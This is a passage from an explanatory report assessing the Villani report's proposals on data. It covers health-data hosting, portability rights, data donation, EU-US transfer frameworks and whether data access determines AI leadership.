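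The hub has not left Microsoft yet. In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 33* (2026), its new director, Hela Ghariani, testified under oath that the infrastructure for a copy of the main SNDS database should be ready between late 2026 and early 2027, but that the hub first needs a security audit and the CNIL's authorisation. She said the hub would keep its Azure service going for another 12 to 18 months to avoid interrupting the more than 250 projects running on it. In May 2026, the Plateforme des données de santé's *Fonctionnalités de la plateforme technologique* (2026) still listed the migration among work under analysis or development. There seems to have been no announcement by early December that the SNDS copy was in place.

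With its own copy, the hub should be able to prepare datasets itself instead of sending code to Cnam and waiting for the results. Ghariani said the copy would not change the earlier steps involving the ethics committee and the CNIL. The hosting dispute therefore explains only part of the delay.

### Villani's advice on cloud providers

Villani had recommended that public bodies use cloud providers. He argued that a specialist would protect data better than the great majority of organisations could, and that small in-house computer centres wasted money and energy. But he wanted European companies to provide the infrastructure for AI, if necessary with the help of a public-private partnership. His experts thought only OVH, a French company, could compete internationally.

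Villani was writing about computing for AI in general, not about where to keep health records. Still, the hub followed the first half of his advice in 2019 but not the second. It avoided complete technical lock-in, as he had asked, so it could leave Azure in theory, but not quickly. By February 2026, it had spent about €10.5 million on Azure. The 2026 selection suggests that the European market has grown since Villani wrote, because the hub compared several offers and chose a company other than OVH.

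### The European Health Data Space

The European Health Data Space is an EU regulation that took effect in March 2025 and applies in stages. It gives patients rights over their electronic records and creates a common system for using health data in research and for other secondary purposes. Most of the rules on secondary use apply from March 2029, and those on some categories, such as genomic data, from 2031.

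Each member state must set up at least one body to handle requests for health data. This body will normally have three months to decide on a request, with a possible extension of three more. If it grants a permit, hospitals, companies and other holders will have to make the data available. Researchers will work in a secure environment and take away only anonymous results. The regulation bans certain uses, such as advertising and setting insurance premiums, and lets people opt out.

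Ghariani said the permit system closely follows the French one. In April 2026, France still had to decide by law how the hub and the CNIL would divide the work.

Where the data is hosted could cause a new dispute. The regulation requires the access bodies to keep data in the EU or in certain countries whose data protection the EU recognises as adequate. France wanted stricter rules, similar to its own SREN law, but did not get them. Ghariani expects the French body to refuse to send data to countries with weaker hosting requirements, and those refusals to be challenged in court. The Commission plans to finish the detailed security rules by mid-2027, and France hopes they will include a right to refuse.

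## What control over data did the report want for citizens and for Europe?

Sharing schemes and sector platforms leave most decisions about data to companies and public bodies. Villani also wanted individuals to be able to send their own data where they thought it would do good, and Europe to keep its power to restrict which data left the EU. He relied on data portability to give individuals this control. Two laws were due to give people in France a right to portability in May 2018.

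### Two rights to retrieve data

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the personal data they have provided to an organisation, in a format that software can read, and transfer it to another. In 2017, the European data protection authorities interpreted "provided" broadly to include what a service records while someone uses it, such as their heart rate or journeys, but not what the service works out from those records, such as a credit score. The right applies only where the organisation relies on the person's consent or a contract with them to process the data.

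According to the English text of AI for Humanity, Article 48 of the 2016 Law for a Digital Republic was wider than Article 20 of the GDPR in one respect. Consumers could retrieve every file they had put online, plus all data that resulted from using their account and that they could consult online, whether or not it was personal, except data the provider had significantly enriched. But Article 48 bound only the largest providers, while Article 20 has no size limit. The difference in scope was also smaller than it looks, since most data in a private account is about its owner and therefore personal.

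CNNum (2015), the French Digital Council, had earlier argued for portability on competition grounds. Dissatisfied users of a cloud storage provider may stay with it because they fear losing their files or having to work hard to retrieve them.

Article 48 seems to have been repealed with the data protection law of June 2018, soon after the report's launch. An amendment dated 9 April 2018, eleven days after the launch, restored a repeal clause that the Senate had deleted, and the Assemblée nationale's law committee adopted it. Forteza (2018), in *Amendement n° CL46*, argued that the Article 48 right overlapped with the European one and that the European one was easier for consumers to use. The consumer code article that once opened the section on data retrieval now sets compensation for customers whose phone number is transferred late or lost when they change operator, as French Business Law's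 *Article L224-42-1* shows.

Forteza's argument was sound for personal data, but the repeal also removed the part of Article 48 that covered non-personal data. A 2019 EU directive on digital content has since restored a little of it. The directive lets consumers who end a contract over a faulty or altered service retrieve non-personal material they created or uploaded.

### Citizen portability

Villani wanted people to use the right not only to change supplier but also to retrieve their data from various services and give it to a public body or researchers for use in the general interest. A research institute that wanted to build AI to detect or treat a disease could appeal to patient communities. A mayor who wanted to improve traffic could ask residents for the records from their transport apps. Villani imagined large local, regional or national campaigns modelled on blood donation.

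In his chapter on ethics, Villani also proposed that people give their data to researchers and campaign groups that test algorithms for discrimination. The testers would then have real user profiles to work with, which they could otherwise get only with help from the company behind the algorithm.

He expected the scheme to give public services new databases and let data circulate under citizens' exclusive control. He also expected that it could start as soon as the GDPR applied, without new obligations on companies.

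Villani accepted that people would need help to exercise the right. He mentioned personaldata.io, a chatbot that sends requests to companies on a user's behalf. He also mentioned personal information management systems, which show users in one place what data different services hold about them and let them adjust who has access. He described both as being at an early stage and wanted the state to encourage them.

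Article 20 only partly covers the patient example. It applies to data from a fitness app or a connected glucose monitor. It does not normally apply to a public hospital's medical records, because the hospital usually keeps them to meet a legal requirement or as part of its public task. Patients can still request a copy under other rules, but those rules do not guarantee a format that researchers can use.

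Consent is a larger difficulty, which the comparison with blood obscures. Donated blood is used once, but a town hall can copy donated data, keep it and combine it with other files. The data may also describe people who never consented, as when a travel history reveals whom the donor visits. Under the GDPR, consent must be specific and people can withdraw it, but developers can't easily remove one person's influence from a model they have already trained. The regulation's preamble also states that consent is unlikely to be freely given when a public authority has clear power over the person. A resident waiting for social housing, for example, might hesitate to refuse the mayor. The phrase "exclusive control" therefore fits the decision to donate better than what happens to the data afterwards.

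People who donate their data also differ from the general population. The UK Biobank, a British research database, invited about nine million people and recruited roughly 5.5 per cent of them. Participants were healthier and better off than the population, and those in their early seventies died at about half the usual rate. Researchers can still learn a lot from such a sample about how one condition leads to another, but they can't use it to estimate how common a disease is. This is a bigger problem for the mayor, because a traffic plan has to reflect how many people travel where, including those without a smartphone.

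Low take-up makes this bias harder to correct. Under Article 20, donors would have to know about the right, ask each service separately, wait up to a month or sometimes longer, and then send the file on. People do donate data when the process is easy and the reason is obvious. In April 2020 Germany's public health institute asked for fitness tracker data to help it detect Covid-19 fevers, and more than 500,000 people gave theirs through an app that connected to their tracker accounts. A city collecting travel data in an ordinary year could expect far fewer donors.

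### What EU law offers donors now

The closest thing to Villani's proposal is "data altruism", which the EU's Data Governance Act introduced in 2022. Non-profit organisations can register to collect data that people or companies donate for purposes such as medical research or better public services. According to datos.gob.es (2026), the Spanish government's open data site, these organisations must report on their funding and activities and get donors' explicit consent, which donors can withdraw. The site gives the example of DATALOG, a Barcelona association that collects urban data and lets researchers analyse some of it in a protected environment.

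By May 2025, twenty months after the data-altruism rules took effect, only one organisation had formally registered, according to MLex's *Data-altruism rulebook dropped by EU Commission due to low uptake* (2025). The Commission dropped its plan for a detailed rulebook because of the low uptake. The count is a poor measure of how much data people donate, because registration is voluntary and universities can collect donations without it. But it suggests that the official label offers organisations too little in return for the work. The Digital Omnibus would lighten the requirements. EDRi (2026) lists this among the changes that shift control towards companies holding data, at the expense of public oversight and individual rights.

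Data altruism gives donors no new way to get their data out of a service, but two other laws do. Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act has required the largest platforms to let users export their data, or send it to a third party they authorise, free of charge, continuously and in real time. This suits the mayor's project much better than a file that arrives a month later. The Act covers Google Maps, for example, but users of a smaller transport app can rely only on Article 20.

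The Data Act does something similar for connected products, such as the farmer's tractor, and the recipient of the data can be a research organisation. It also addresses the cloud lock-in that CNNum described, since from January 2027 providers will no longer be allowed to charge customers for switching.

The EU's European Health Data Space will make medical records available for research unless patients opt out, rather than relying on patients to donate them. This should produce larger and more representative databases than donation could, but it gives up the active choice on which Villani's idea was based.

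### Harm to groups

Portability, like the rest of the GDPR, gives individuals rights over data about them. Villani thought this missed part of the problem, because an algorithm can use statistics that identify nobody and still affect everyone in a neighbourhood. He gave the example of aggregated figures that lead police to patrol, or Amazon to deliver, more often in certain districts. If the figures reflect past discrimination, the algorithm repeats it, and residents have no personal file to inspect or correct.

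Villani also drew on the work of the American privacy philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who treats data as dependent on context. A single record can reveal something about several people, and machine learning finds correlations that apply to whole groups. People can ask what happens to their own data, and sometimes object, but they can't forbid a particular use of the patterns drawn from everyone's data. Lawmakers and regulators can, for instance by deciding on what grounds a company may refuse someone insurance or a job.

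Villani's remedies were modest compared with the problems he described. He proposed that developers assess the risk of discrimination before using a system, alongside the privacy assessment that the GDPR already requires in some cases. He also wanted associations to be able to win compensation in group actions over personal data, because French law then allowed them only to seek an end to an infringement.

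France made the second change almost at once. The data protection bill that the Assemblée nationale adopted in May 2018 allowed group actions to seek compensation for material and moral harm if the cause arose after 24 May. The bill had been before parliament since December 2017, so the report may not have been the reason. A group action of this kind still requires a breach of personal data law. It helps many individuals with the same complaint, but it doesn't cover the harm from anonymous statistics that Villani described.

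Discrimination law covers some of that harm. France has prohibited discrimination based on where people live since 2014, so the gap is smaller than the report suggested, although victims must first discover what the algorithm did. The EU's AI Act requires some users of high-risk systems, mainly public bodies, to assess the effects on groups as well as individuals, much as Villani wanted. However, the Act's rules on predictive policing concern predictions about people, so they largely don't cover software that ranks streets for patrols, which was one of Villani's examples.

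### Data leaving Europe

Villani firmly opposed writing the "free flow of data" into trade treaties. Under this principle, for which large American companies had long lobbied, countries agree not to restrict data crossing their borders. Far more data went from Europe to the United States than came back, so he expected American companies to gain most. He also thought Europe would lose its freedom to regulate these flows later. The Commission can withdraw its own decision to allow transfers, but it can't rewrite a treaty without the other party's agreement.

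The EU has since accepted qualified versions of such clauses. Its agreement with Japan on data flows took effect in July 2024, and it signed a digital trade agreement with Singapore in May 2025. Both limit restrictions on cross-border data but preserve each side's right to protect personal data. That exception avoids part of the loss Villani feared, but it does less to protect industrial data, which he hoped Europe could benefit from.

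Transfers of personal data to the United States already had a separate legal basis, the Privacy Shield. The Commission had decided that American companies that committed to certain principles gave Europeans' data adequate protection. Villani considered the guarantees insufficient and called the arrangement transitional. He wanted a stronger agreement, which would also give European companies a stable framework.

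He was right about the Privacy Shield. The EU's Court of Justice annulled it in July 2020, as it had the earlier Safe Harbor arrangement in 2015. According to WilmerHale's *European Court of Justice to Review Challenge to EU-U.S. Data Privacy Framework* (2025), the court found both times that American surveillance practices did not meet EU standards for privacy and redress. After the 2020 ruling, companies relied mostly on standard contracts until the Commission approved a third arrangement, the Data Privacy Framework, in July 2023.

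The new framework included a Data Protection Review Court, where Europeans can complain about American surveillance. Philippe Latombe, a French member of parliament, asked the EU's General Court to annul the framework, and lost on 3 September 2025. He appealed to the Court of Justice on 31 October. His four grounds, set out in the Official Journal of the European Union's *Case C-703/25 P* (2025), are that:

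- the rules for appointing and dismissing the review court's judges do not make it independent;
- the review court was not established by law;
- American agencies can collect data in bulk without prior authorisation from an independent authority;
- the President can secretly update the list of purposes for which they do so.

Nash (2025), in *The European Commission's Rejection of Latombe*, warned that the framework remained politically fragile despite its victory. On 29 June 2026 the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the President could dismiss a member of the Federal Trade Commission without cause. This agency enforces the framework against companies, and EU law requires independent supervision of data protection. noyb is the campaign group of Max Schrems, whose cases ended the two earlier arrangements. Its *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026) argues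 that the whole framework has collapsed, because the European Commission's decision refers to the independent agency 259 times.

*EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework* (Duball, 2026) reports that an American official saw no practical effect on enforcement, while a Commission official said the ruling mainly concerned the framework's commercial side, not government access to data. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, was worried enough to ask for a review in July.

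In mid-November the framework was still in force, with more than 3,700 participating organisations, and Latombe's appeal was pending. The General Court had judged the framework on the facts of 2023, so his case was poorly suited to raising the new objection. Schrems was drafting a separate challenge. Eight years after Villani asked for a stable agreement, European companies still don't have one.

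### Does access to data decide who leads in AI?

These protections would bring little competitive advantage if Villani was wrong about the importance of data. General-purpose language models, which have dominated the field since he wrote, are the hardest to reconcile with his view. Their developers train them largely on text from the public web, which a European company can collect as easily as an American one, subject to copyright and privacy law.

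Two models from 2025 show that developers with similar amounts of training text can produce models of different quality. In January, DeepSeek, a Chinese company with no search engine or social network of its own, released R1, which came close to the best American reasoning models of the time. R1's underlying model was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, or fragments of text. DeepSeek's founder had said that the company's main constraint was access to advanced chips. In September, Swiss public institutions released Apertus, an open model they had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of public data while respecting websites' opt-outs. It was capable but well short of the leading models.

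Computing power and capital are much less evenly spread. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three-quarters of the computing performance in the AI supercomputers the group tracked, and China had 15 per cent. Stanford University's AI Index put American private investment in AI at $109 billion in 2024, compared with $4.5 billion in the United Kingdom. Amazon alone forecast capital spending of about $200 billion for 2026, much of it for AI.

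The French company Mistral's record suggests that talent was not Europe's main shortage either. Its three founders came from Google DeepMind and Meta, and it produced competitive models within a year of being founded in 2023. In September 2025 it raised €1.7 billion, a very large sum for Europe. Anthropic, an American competitor, raised $13 billion in the same month.

Data still matters. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit over pirated books, and developers pay experts to write and grade examples. Companies with hundreds of millions of users also learn from how people use their products, an advantage similar to the one Villani attributed to the large platforms. But for general models, data looks like one requirement among several, and Europe's shortage of computing power and capital seems more serious.

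Villani's case is much stronger for data from specific sectors, such as medicine. DeepSeek trained an experimental version of R1 to reason by trial and error, using software to check its answers to mathematics and programming problems. Medicine has no such automatic check, as he had pointed out, so developers need records of what happened to real patients, and those records are not on the web.

Delphi-2M, which European researchers published in September 2025, is probably the best example. It estimates a person's future risk of more than 1,000 diseases from their medical history. The researchers trained it on data from about 400,000 UK Biobank participants and tested it on 1.9 million people in Denmark, where it was somewhat less accurate but still useful. The model has only 2.2 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), while large language models have many billions. A university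 could afford the computing, so access to good records mattered far more than budget.

The UK Biobank can decide which researchers use its records and for what purpose, but its research platform runs on Amazon's cloud, so control over access has not brought full sovereignty.
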